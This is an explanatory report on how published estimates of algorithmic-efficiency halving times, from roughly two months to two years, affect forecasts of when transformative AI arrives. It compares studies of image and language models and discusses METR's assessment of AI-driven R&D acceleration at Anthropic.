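# Which conclusions about AI's arrival hold across the plausible range of algorithmic halving times

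## What halving times measure and how forecasts use them

Algorithmic progress in AI is the discovery of training methods that need less computation to reach a given level of performance. Researchers often express its speed as a halving time, which is how long better algorithms take to halve the training computation needed for that level. Some call the same quantity an efficiency doubling time. Published estimates range from about two months to about two years.

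Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a system. During training, a computer runs the system on examples, measures its errors, adjusts its internal numbers (the parameters) and repeats. For language models, a common approximation of the total is six times the number of parameters times the number of pieces of text (tokens) in the training data.

Many conclusions about the arrival of advanced AI depend on the halving time. Forecasters use it to estimate when transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, will arrive. They also use it to estimate takeoff durations, the time between two stated levels of AI ability. Lawmakers who set a compute threshold, a training size in FLOP above which a rule applies, need it to judge how long the threshold will apply to the systems they meant to regulate.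 Because estimates of the halving time differ this much, a conclusion that follows from one may be false under another.

### Two models of equal performance

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, for example, Hernandez and Brown (2020) counted the operations needed to train later image classifiers to the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 design. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard labelled collection. EfficientNet-b0, published in 2019, reached that accuracy with 44 times fewer operations, because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half the arithmetic per pass. Based on the data table for OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency*, EfficientNet-b0 needed about 6 × 10^15 FLOP, so AlexNet needed roughly 2.6 × 10^17.

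A factor of 44 is about five and a half halvings. Over seven years, that is one every 15 or 16 months, and Hernandez and Brown report 16. The estimate depends partly on how long AlexNet, the older model, was trained. It had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If training had stopped there, the measured factor would have been 30 and the halving time about 17 months.

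Counting money instead of FLOP changes the result much more. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported training a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, for about $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The original cost about $43,000. The cost therefore fell 600-fold in seven years, halving every nine months, but some of the fall came from cheaper chips. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) roughly guesses that hardware prices contributed a factor of 6, running the hardware better 2.5, better learning algorithms 5 and better data 8. Only the last two reduce the FLOP required. Together they reduce it by a factor of 40, which gives a halving time of about 16 months for the same pair of models.

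Better data counts as algorithmic progress in that sum, as it does in most estimates. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, could not separate improved data from improved use of data, and their figure includes both. That figure covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but not the later stages that teach it to follow instructions or reason at length.

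AlexNet and GPT-2 are both examples of catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability. Forecasts of new abilities depend on frontier progress, the efficiency gains that let the largest training runs do what no system has done before. Either kind of progress can be faster. Catch-up is faster with distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, the model it learned from, with 3% of the training compute. But as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out, a developer cannot use distillation to surpass the best existing model. Hernandez and Brown suspect that the larger error is in the other direction, with catch-up measurements understating frontier progress. By the time an ability first appears, new ideas may already have greatly reduced the compute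 it requires, and a measurement that begins with the first success misses that reduction. They think that enlarging an earlier game-playing system to match AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, could have taken 1,000 times the compute or more.

### Converting a halving time into a yearly rate

If the halving time is H months, a year contains 12/H halvings, so efficiency grows by a factor of 2^(12/H) each year. Forecasters usually work in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. Since the base-ten logarithm of 2 is about 0.301, the yearly gain is about 12 × 0.301 / H, or 3.61/H OOM.

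| Halving time | Efficiency gain per year | OOM per year | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 64× | 1.81 | 7 months |
| 5 months | 5.3× | 0.72 | 1.4 years |
| 8 months | 2.8× | 0.45 | 2.2 years |
| 14 months | 1.8× | 0.26 | 3.9 years |
| 22 months | 1.5× | 0.16 | 6.1 years |

These five reference values come from two versions of a paper by Ho and colleagues. One is their central estimate of 8 months. The other four are the ends of their intervals, which are 5 to 14 months in the preprint and 2 to 22 months in the conference version.

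Conversely, dividing 3.61 by the yearly gain in OOM gives the halving time in months. The often-repeated figure of a threefold gain a year is 0.48 OOM, or a halving time of about 7.6 months. At the fast end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives 1.76 OOM a year, or a halving time of about two months.

A change of a given number of months affects the rate of progress much more when the halving time is short. Lengthening it from 2 months to 5 cuts progress by 1.08 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, while lengthening it from 14 to 22 cuts progress by 0.09. A disagreement among the fast estimates therefore changes a forecast more than a disagreement among the slow ones that spans more months.

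### Effective compute and the forecasting formula

New systems get stronger because developers use more compute as well as better algorithms. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, the physical compute of frontier language models, meaning the FLOP actually used in a training run, has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That is a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 OOM a year.

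Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, relative to a base year. Davidson (2023) suggests in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software, as an illustration. In an early calculation, Hernandez and Brown found that effective compute grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018, because the physical compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and efficiency on the AlexNet task rose 25-fold. These gains can be added when they are expressed in orders of magnitude (5.5 + 1.4 = 6.9).

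The basic forecasting formula follows from that addition. Let G be the effective-compute gap, the factor in OOM between today's effective compute and what some milestone requires. Physical compute grows by c OOM a year and algorithmic efficiency by a OOM a year, where a = 3.61/H. After t years effective compute has risen by (c + a) × t. The milestone arrives when that rise equals G, which gives the waiting time T in years:

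T = G / (c + a)

Davidson puts it as distance divided by speed.

Growth in physical compute reduces the effect of the halving time. If c were zero, T would be proportional to H, and the wait for the milestone would be eleven times as long with a halving time of 22 months as with one of 2 months. With c at 0.7, it is only 2.9 times as long. The wait cannot exceed G/c, however slow algorithmic progress is.

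Forecasting models differ mainly in how they estimate G and how they model changes in the rates. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes how these models built on one another. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report estimated the requirement from the compute needed to train something like a human brain, and converted expected algorithmic progress into its equivalent in compute. Davidson's model and GATE, a later model from the research group Epoch AI, kept that kind of estimate and added the speed-up that comes when AI does part of the research. The AI Futures Project sets the requirement by extending a trend in the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete.

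Some of these models use the halving time twice, to estimate past progress and to project future progress. Davidson states the requirement in terms of 2020 algorithms, so a forecaster who starts from a later year must first work out how much efficiency has improved since then. Six years of progress closes 2.7 orders of magnitude of the gap at a halving time of 8 months, but 1.0 at 22 months. A slower rate therefore leaves a larger gap at the start of the forecast and also closes it more slowly.

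The formula assumes constant rates, but the AI Futures Project gives reasons why they may change. Chip production, investment and energy supply may limit the growth of compute, and AI that does AI research may speed up the growth of efficiency. If the rates vary, forecasters have to find the milestone's date by adding up the yearly gains until they reach G, instead of by a single division.

A second assumption is that the milestone depends only on effective compute. On this assumption, Davidson states, some amount of compute, perhaps a huge one, would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, and all later software lowers that amount. It also means that developers reach the milestone by improving and scaling up current kinds of systems, and that the supply of training data is not a separate input. Anyone who thinks human-level AI requires a new kind of idea will therefore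 reject the formula, whatever the halving time.

Using one number for a also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that most of the measured gains have come from scale-dependent improvements, which save a larger proportion in larger runs. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. According to Epoch AI, they found that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. When improvements depend on scale in this way, some of the growth in a results from the growth in c, so slowing the growth in c would also slow the growth in a.

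The two rates can also overlap if a forecaster counts the same gain in both. Byrnes imagines a company that buys more chips, sees the share of their capacity it uses drop from 60% to 40%, and then brings it back to 60% through better engineering. If the forecaster had already counted the new chips at 60% use, treating the recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain would count it twice.

### What it means for a conclusion to hold

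A conclusion holds across the range if it stays true at every one of the five reference values, with the other assumptions at defensible settings. A setting is defensible if there is evidence or a serious argument for it. It must also stay put while the halving time varies, since a forecaster who may pick a new requirement for each halving time can rescue almost any conclusion. (Where a model states its requirement in terms of a past year's algorithms, the requirement stays put and G moves.)

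Two invented claims illustrate the test. Suppose that at the start of 2027 a milestone is 5 OOM of effective compute away and physical compute is growing by 0.6 OOM a year. The first claim is that the milestone will arrive in 2031.

The second claim is that it arrives "more likely than not within 30 years". Suppose the forecaster is unsure of the gap and thinks it is equally likely to be above or below 5 OOM. The claim is then true if progress over 30 years exceeds 5 OOM. Physical compute could hardly keep growing by 0.6 OOM a year for that long, because training runs would become 10^18 times larger, so the last column of the table assumes average growth of only 0.1 OOM a year.

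| Halving time | Wait for 5 OOM (c = 0.6) | Year of arrival | OOM gained in 30 years (c = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.1 years | 2029 | 57 |
| 5 months | 3.8 years | 2030 | 25 |
| 8 months | 4.8 years | 2031 | 17 |
| 14 months | 5.8 years | 2032 | 11 |
| 22 months | 6.5 years | 2033 | 7.9 |

The conclusion that AI arrives in 2031 doesn't hold across the range, because it is true at a halving time of 8 months but false at the other four values. AI is more likely than not to arrive within 30 years at all five values, with almost 3 orders of magnitude to spare in the slowest case.

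Whether a claim holds across the range of halving times is separate from whether it is true. The thirty-year claim holds at every value in the table, but it would be false if the milestone needed something that no amount of effective compute supplies. The milestone could still arrive in 2031, even though that claim does not hold across the range, because this failure means only that nobody can be confident of the year without first narrowing down the halving time. The reference values are also not equally likely. Three of the four besides the central estimate could be far off, and a claim that fails only at 2 months is weakened less than one that is true only at 8 months.

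A conclusion that holds across the range of halving times can still depend on other assumptions. If physical compute did not grow at all for thirty years, a halving time of 22 months would yield 4.9 OOM, just short of what the second claim needs. If the forecaster's even-odds gap were 9 OOM instead of 5, the claim would also fail at 22 months but hold at 14. A forecaster therefore has to defend the size of the gap and the growth of physical compute separately from the halving time.

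Some statements hold at all five reference values only because they are vague. "Advanced AI will arrive eventually" would be true for any gap that effective compute can close. The thirty-year claim is more specific, and an even-odds gap of 60 OOM would make it false at every halving time in the table.

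## How wide the plausible range is

Central estimates of the halving time published between 2020 and 2025 range from 2 to 16 months. Most of the intervals around them have an upper end of 25 months or less, but one extends far enough to include no progress at all. None of the estimates covers progress after 2025, so they would not reflect a faster rate in 2026. The estimates differ partly because researchers measured different kinds of progress, and partly because better methods and larger training runs arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

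### Image recognition

Hernandez and Brown estimated a halving time of 16 months by re-implementing 15 published image classifiers. Their estimate, which Cotra's biological anchors report took as a starting point, describes progress only at AlexNet's level of accuracy.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, instead fitted a statistical model to published ImageNet results, starting from a collection of 124 systems. In their model, accuracy depends on the logarithm of training compute and on the year. The halving time is the number of years of progress that improve accuracy as much as a doubling of compute does:

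halving time = ln 2 × (effect of compute) / (effect of one year)

The estimates of the two effects are 0.154 and 0.159, which give a halving time of about 8 months. Repeating the calculation on resampled data gave an average of 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

Erdil and Besiroglu also recalculated the halving time for different levels of accuracy, meaning the share of photographs that a system labels correctly on its first guess. The compute needed to reach 60%, close to AlexNet's level, halved every 7.7 months. It halved every 6.7 months at 80%, every 5.4 months at 84%, and every 0.67 months, or about 20 days, at 88%. Better methods save little compute on an easy target, because developers can reach it by enlarging an old design. An old design might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach a hard target, so nearly all of the improvement there counts as algorithmic.

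Most of this tenfold swing comes from the last step. The best systems trained without extra images scored about 87%, so 88% was at the edge of what anyone had achieved. Between 60% and 84%, the choice of threshold changes the halving time by less than a third. Halving times estimated for abilities that have only just appeared are therefore likely to be shorter and less reliable than those for older abilities.

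### One language-model estimate with two intervals

Ho and colleagues estimated the 8-month halving time from language models released between 2012 and 2023. They collected more than 400 models, 231 of which had enough published information to use, and measured how well each predicted text from Wikipedia and from Penn Treebank, an older standard collection.

They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error L to its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

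L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then let N and D count for more each year, so that a billion parameters in 2023 are as effective as a larger number in 2014. Suppose better methods double the value of each parameter every T_N months and the value of each token every T_D months. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, the halving time for compute, T_C, follows from 1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D. If T_N were 24 months and T_D were 12, T_C would be 8 months.

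The preprint's 95% interval of 5 to 14 months is narrower than the conference version's 90% interval of 2 to 22 mainly because the two abstracts report different calculations. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants of their formula, some of which let the constants differ between text collections or change over time. The preprint's abstract reports only the variant they preferred, which gave 8.4 months and an interval of 4.5 to 14.3. The conference abstract pools the results of many variants, which gave 7.5 months and an interval of 1.7 to 22.5. (The body of the conference paper calls that a 95% interval, and the abstract calls it 90%.)

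Most of the widening comes from pooling model variants, although Epoch AI attributes it to updated data. Ho and colleagues had already found an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months in the preprint when they pooled their ten best variants. The new data did lower the preferred variant's estimate from 8.4 months to 6.1, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3. The wider interval is better for testing a forecast because nobody knows which variant is right, though Ho and colleagues are sceptical of its shortest halving times.

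### Benchmarks and task lengths

Predicting Wikipedia text is a poor measure of what people want from AI. Tests of useful abilities soon stop registering progress because models score close to 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. A model's expected score depends on the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, so two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models whose benchmarks overlap with theirs.

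They then assumed that capability equals k × ln(compute) + b, where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Llama, Meta's family of language models, because each generation used one training recipe. k averaged 0.168. Among models that set new records, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year, which means it halved every 4.6 months.

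The result depends heavily on k. The first two generations of Llama gave rates of 5× and 4× a year, but Llama 3.1 gave 20×, and the intervals across all three ran from 1× (no progress) to 50×. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 differed. When they used the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable models, the central rate rose to 9× a year, with estimates from 3× to 40×.

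In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used the time horizon measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Whitfill and colleagues estimated how much the horizon grows with compute when the algorithms stay the same, calculated how fast effective compute must have grown to produce the observed trend, and subtracted the growth in physical compute.

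With rounded numbers, the horizon doubled every seven months, and a 1% increase in compute lengthened it by about 0.45%. Effective compute must then have grown about 14-fold a year. Physical compute grew about fourfold, so algorithms account for the remaining factor of about 3.5. The full calculation also gives 3.5, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 37. This corresponds to a halving time of 6.6 months, with an interval of 2.3 to 12.5 months. The estimate includes post-training, the stages after a model has learned to predict text, which the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues leaves out. But the 0.45% comes from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

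### Catch-up progress from 2023 to 2025

The fastest estimates come from Aaron Scher's analysis for MIRI, which measured catch-up progress alone. Scher chose a series of levels on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level, he fitted a line to the training compute and release dates of the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. A weighted average of the slopes gives a 57-fold reduction in compute a year, or a halving time of 2 months. The median slope gives a 16-fold reduction, or 3 months.

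No line had more than eight models on it, and some had only two. At one level, the compute requirement seemed to fall almost 30,000-fold a year, a rate that Epoch AI dismisses as an outlier. Leaving out just that level would reduce the weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold but would hardly change the median.

A critic objected that the result came from two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers had used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with much less. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that the two models did not explain the result but still thought it too high. Developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and newer models achieve part of their score by reasoning at length, which uses extra compute after training,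 when they answer questions.

The remaining disagreement was small. The critic forecast that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025, would fall about 13-fold in a year, with an 80% range of about 4 to 63. Scher's best guess for catch-up progress was 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

| Estimate | What it covers | Halving time (months) | Interval (months) |
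|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 16 | none |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 9 | 4–25 |
| Ho and colleagues, preprint | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 8 | 5–14 |
| Ho and colleagues, conference | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 8 | 2–22 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 38 benchmarks | 4.6 | 2 to no progress |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of software tasks | 6.6 | 2.3–12.5 |
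| Scher, for MIRI | Catch-up on ten benchmarks, 2023–2025 | 2 or 3 | 1.6–12 |

### Improvements that need scale

At a halving time of about 8 months, better algorithms would have reduced the compute requirement about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. Ho and colleagues point out that they never observed a gain of that size directly. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the inventions responsible. In ablation experiments, they removed improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error.

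Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two. Together they made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains, because the improvements partly overlap. The experiments did not test better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, or mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. Including published estimates for these three raises the total to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

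To explain the rest, the researchers turned to the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which grows with compute. They extrapolate that at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributes a factor of 352. A 2022 correction to the rule for dividing compute between parameters and data, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. The product is about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the first two factors, which both depend on scale, account for 88% of it.

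A factor of 3,360 over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023 works out to a factor of 2.1 per year, or a halving time of 11 months. Comparing this with the 8 months of Ho and colleagues is better than comparing the two totals, because the 22,000 covers nine years and the 3,360 covers eleven.

If improvements depend on scale, a measured halving time can be short even when nobody is inventing anything. Byrnes imagines developers switching to transformers in 2018 and then only making them larger. Their algorithms would seem to improve every year when measured against LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues quantify a similar case, in which compute grows at its historical rate and the transformer design stays the same. The transformers appear to gain 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, a halving time of 17 months, but make no progress when measured against an ordinary transformer.

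Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, while the conclusions are extrapolated to about 10^23. Gundlach and colleagues concede that better settings for large LSTMs, which few people have looked for, could narrow the gap. But when they varied the difference in how the two designs scale by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the evidence as ruling out the usual model, in which capability is algorithmic quality multiplied by training compute. It offers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them.

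### How developers choose their compute

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises a different objection to the 2024 study. Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms. In reality, some have better algorithms than others, and developers probably decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. If so, the formula attributes some of the effect of good algorithms to compute, or the reverse.

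The error can go in either direction. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the formula attributes too much progress to data and understates algorithmic progress. If good algorithms let developers compete with less data, the formula overstates algorithmic progress. In Whitfill's simulations, where the true rate was 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between data and algorithmic quality produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%.

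Whitfill suspects that Ho and colleagues overestimated the rate of algorithmic progress. They calculate the rate by dividing by β, an exponent that measures how quickly error falls as data increases, and they estimated β at about 0.04. In experiments that hold algorithms fixed, β is about 0.37. If that value is right, they overstated the rate about ninefold. Applying that correction to the whole estimate would lengthen the halving time from 8 months to about six years, far longer than any of the reference values.

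There are good reasons to doubt a correction that large. Whitfill calls it a first-pass estimate because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the sizes of the models they studied. The benchmark and time-horizon estimates also avoid much of the problem, because they measure the effect of compute within families of models that share one training recipe. They put algorithmic progress at about 6 times a year and 3.5 times a year respectively, and Whitfill is lead author on the second. A smaller bias remains possible, and an overstatement by a factor of 2.75 would turn a halving time of 8 months into 22.

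### Data and post-training

Several researchers argue that most of what these studies call algorithmic progress is better training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge says that developers mostly scaled up models and data from 2022 to 2024, though he thinks new architectures and training methods have contributed more since then. Epoch AI adds that the data company Surge AI had revenue of more than $1 billion, which suggests that developers value better data highly.

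Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by improving the model and the data separately. They changed the model from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the data from OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger and more carefully filtered collection from 2025. Most of the gain came from the data, but they think it is naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less.

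Whether the yearly gain came from data or code doesn't matter to a forecaster who needs only its size, but it does affect which measurements to believe. Filtering data for educational text, for instance, should raise scores on reasoning tests more than it improves prediction of Wikipedia articles. This may be one reason why estimates based on benchmarks show faster progress than those based on text prediction.

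Estimates also differ in how they treat post-training. The 2024 study leaves it out, and the newer ones capture only part of it, because developers publish little about how much compute they use for it. Epoch AI's survey cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained about tenfold in efficiency on some mathematics and science tests. Spread over three years, that gain would add 0.33 OOM a year and raise a threefold yearly rate to more than sixfold, close to the benchmark estimate. But a change of this kind happens once, so counting it as part of a permanent trend assumes that developers will keep finding others as large.

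### The slowest and fastest readings of the evidence

Byrnes draws the most sceptical conclusion. He thinks that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm have cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten since 2018. That is about 30% a year, or a halving time of about 32 months. He allows a factor of up to 3 for mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5 for five smaller changes, and 2 for tricks that Gundlach and colleagues left out. Byrnes wrote quickly and says he is no expert on training language models. His figure also excludes better data, which he considers important, so the halving time is too long to use as an estimate for all progress.

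Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study, accepts much of the criticism in Epoch AI's 2026 survey. He calls Whitfill's objection potentially devastating and thinks that data quality and scale-dependence both played an important role. Yet his best guess for the rate of progress has risen. Including post-training, he now puts it at about 10 times a year (80% interval 2 to 50), which is a halving time of 3.6 months (2.1 to 12).

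Ho's main reason is that different methods all find severalfold gains per year. He also cites OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on a broad test of knowledge. That comparison implies a 2- to 5-fold gain per year. Finally, capabilities rose in the year before he wrote even though training compute grew little, and scale-dependent improvements cannot easily explain that rise.

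But Ho also gives a reason to doubt his own figure of 10 times a year. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it would be a million times as efficient, which he finds hard to believe given how similar the two designs are. At a halving time of 2 months, the factor would be in the tens of billions. Efficiency may improve that fast in a short burst, or while developers catch up with a recent model, but it is very unlikely to do so on average over a longer period.

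Policy papers tend to quote only part of this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives efficiency gains of 2 to 6 times a year, or halving times of 12 to 4.6 months. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, gives 3 to 60 times a year, or 7.6 to 2 months. Neither range includes the slow half of the conference interval, which extends to 22 months.

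### Ranges for three kinds of progress

The arrival date of a new ability depends on frontier progress, and how quickly it then spreads to developers with less compute depends on catch-up progress. If regulation or a chip shortage stops training runs from growing, progress depends on gains that do not need larger scale.

| Kind of progress | Defensible halving time | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
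| Frontier | 3 to 14 months | 16× to 1.8× |
| Catch-up | 2 to 12 months | 64× to 2× |
| With training compute held fixed | 8 to 32 months | 2.8× to 1.3× |

These ranges are judgements about the evidence, not confidence intervals. The range for frontier progress rests on the least direct evidence, because measuring it properly would require knowing what earlier methods could have done with far more compute, and nobody ran those experiments at the time. The fast end includes Ho's best guess of 3.6 months. The slow end includes the 11 months implied by Gundlach and colleagues and the 12.5 months at the edge of the time-horizon interval. Halving times of 2 and 22 months are less likely but possible, the first as a temporary burst and the second if selection bias is moderately large.

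Catch-up progress is easier to observe, and estimates of it disagree less than the headline figures suggest. Scher's median, his critic's forecast and Ho's best guess all imply a halving time of 3 to 4 months. The slow end of the range covers comparisons over longer periods, such as GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b. Catch-up with a much older model can be slower still (16 months for GPT-2), but such cases matter less to anyone worried about the spread of recent abilities.

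The rate of algorithmic progress at fixed compute depends on the amount of compute. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a developer limited to 10^16 FLOP might have gained only a factor of 20 in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, a halving time of about 31 months. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the same inventions gave a factor of 3,360, a halving time of 11 months. Allowing a further factor of three for better data shortens that to 10 months, and post-training could shorten it to about 8.

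However, most of the gain at the larger size came from the transformer, which today's developers already use. If compute stayed at today's level, further gains would have to come from new ideas, including any that work only in very large runs. The fast end of the range assumes another invention as important as the transformer about once a decade. The slow end, close to Byrnes's 32 months, assumes only small improvements. It is outside the five reference values, so a conclusion about a halt in compute growth could hold at 22 months and still fail elsewhere in the defensible range.

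## Whether the rate stays constant

The forecasting formula assumes that algorithms keep improving at a constant rate. That rate could fall if better algorithms come mainly from experiments and the compute for those experiments grows more slowly, or rise if AI systems take over part of the research. Evidence from late 2026 suggests that progress has already sped up at Anthropic and OpenAI, but researchers disagree about the cause, and some proposed causes would last longer than others.

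### Progress that depends on compute

Whitfill and colleagues modelled how a slowdown in compute would affect the growth of AI time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The longest horizon and OpenAI's compute for research and training both grew at roughly constant exponential rates from 2019 to 2025.

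Their model links these two trends. The time horizon, Y, depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = F(A × C)

Efficiency improves through experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. If E grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate, where the extra experiments just make up for the harder ideas. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that most of this adjustment takes only months.

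They then assume that developers divide their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, so C and E both grow at the same rate, g. Effective compute then grows at (1 + λ/β) × g, and the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that. Halving g therefore halves the time horizon's growth rate and doubles the algorithmic halving time. They estimate that compute grew fourfold a year and efficiency 3.5-fold, which makes λ/β about 0.9. If compute grew only twofold a year, efficiency would grow 1.9-fold, and the halving time would lengthen from 6.6 months to about 13.

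The model's most contestable assumption is that extra researchers, human or artificial, achieve nothing without more compute for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which artificial researchers speed up progress without more hardware. In an appendix, they add research labour to the model and find the same result if its growth slows along with that of compute.

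They also require that a given percentage increase in compute lengthen the horizon by a fixed percentage at every scale. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in horizons across about four orders of magnitude of compute, or 95% after correcting for how the developers balanced parameters against data. The line flattened slightly for the largest models, and the researchers do not consider evidence from two families decisive.

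Time horizons may also be an uneven scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. AI systems find tasks that take people 30 minutes hardly more difficult than tasks that take people 2 minutes, but difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

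Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its spending up to 2030. In their forecast, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI systems reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, the date given by the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The delay is longer for more demanding milestones because more of the remaining progress comes after the slowdown.

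By the same reasoning, the waiting times for the invented milestone 5 OOM away would change if the growth of physical compute fell by half, from 0.6 to 0.3 OOM a year.

| Halving time before the slowdown | Wait with no slowdown | Wait if algorithms keep their pace | Wait if algorithms slow with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.1 years | 2.4 years | 4.2 years |
| 5 months | 3.8 years | 4.9 years | 7.6 years |
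| 8 months | 4.8 years | 6.7 years | 9.5 years |
| 14 months | 5.8 years | 9.0 years | 11.7 years |
| 22 months | 6.5 years | 10.8 years | 13.1 years |

Under the constant-rate formula, a slowdown in compute adds only about four months to the wait if the halving time is 2 months. But if algorithmic progress depends on compute, it also slows and offsets less of the compute shortage, so the wait doubles.

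If compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would continue in this model, because developers could still run experiments on the chips they had. But efficiency would grow by a smaller percentage each year. The range of 8 to 32 months for halving times at fixed compute would then apply only to the first years of the halt, and later halving times would be longer.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

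The main evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

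This estimate is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that either the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

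METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which a forecaster would need to update the halving time.

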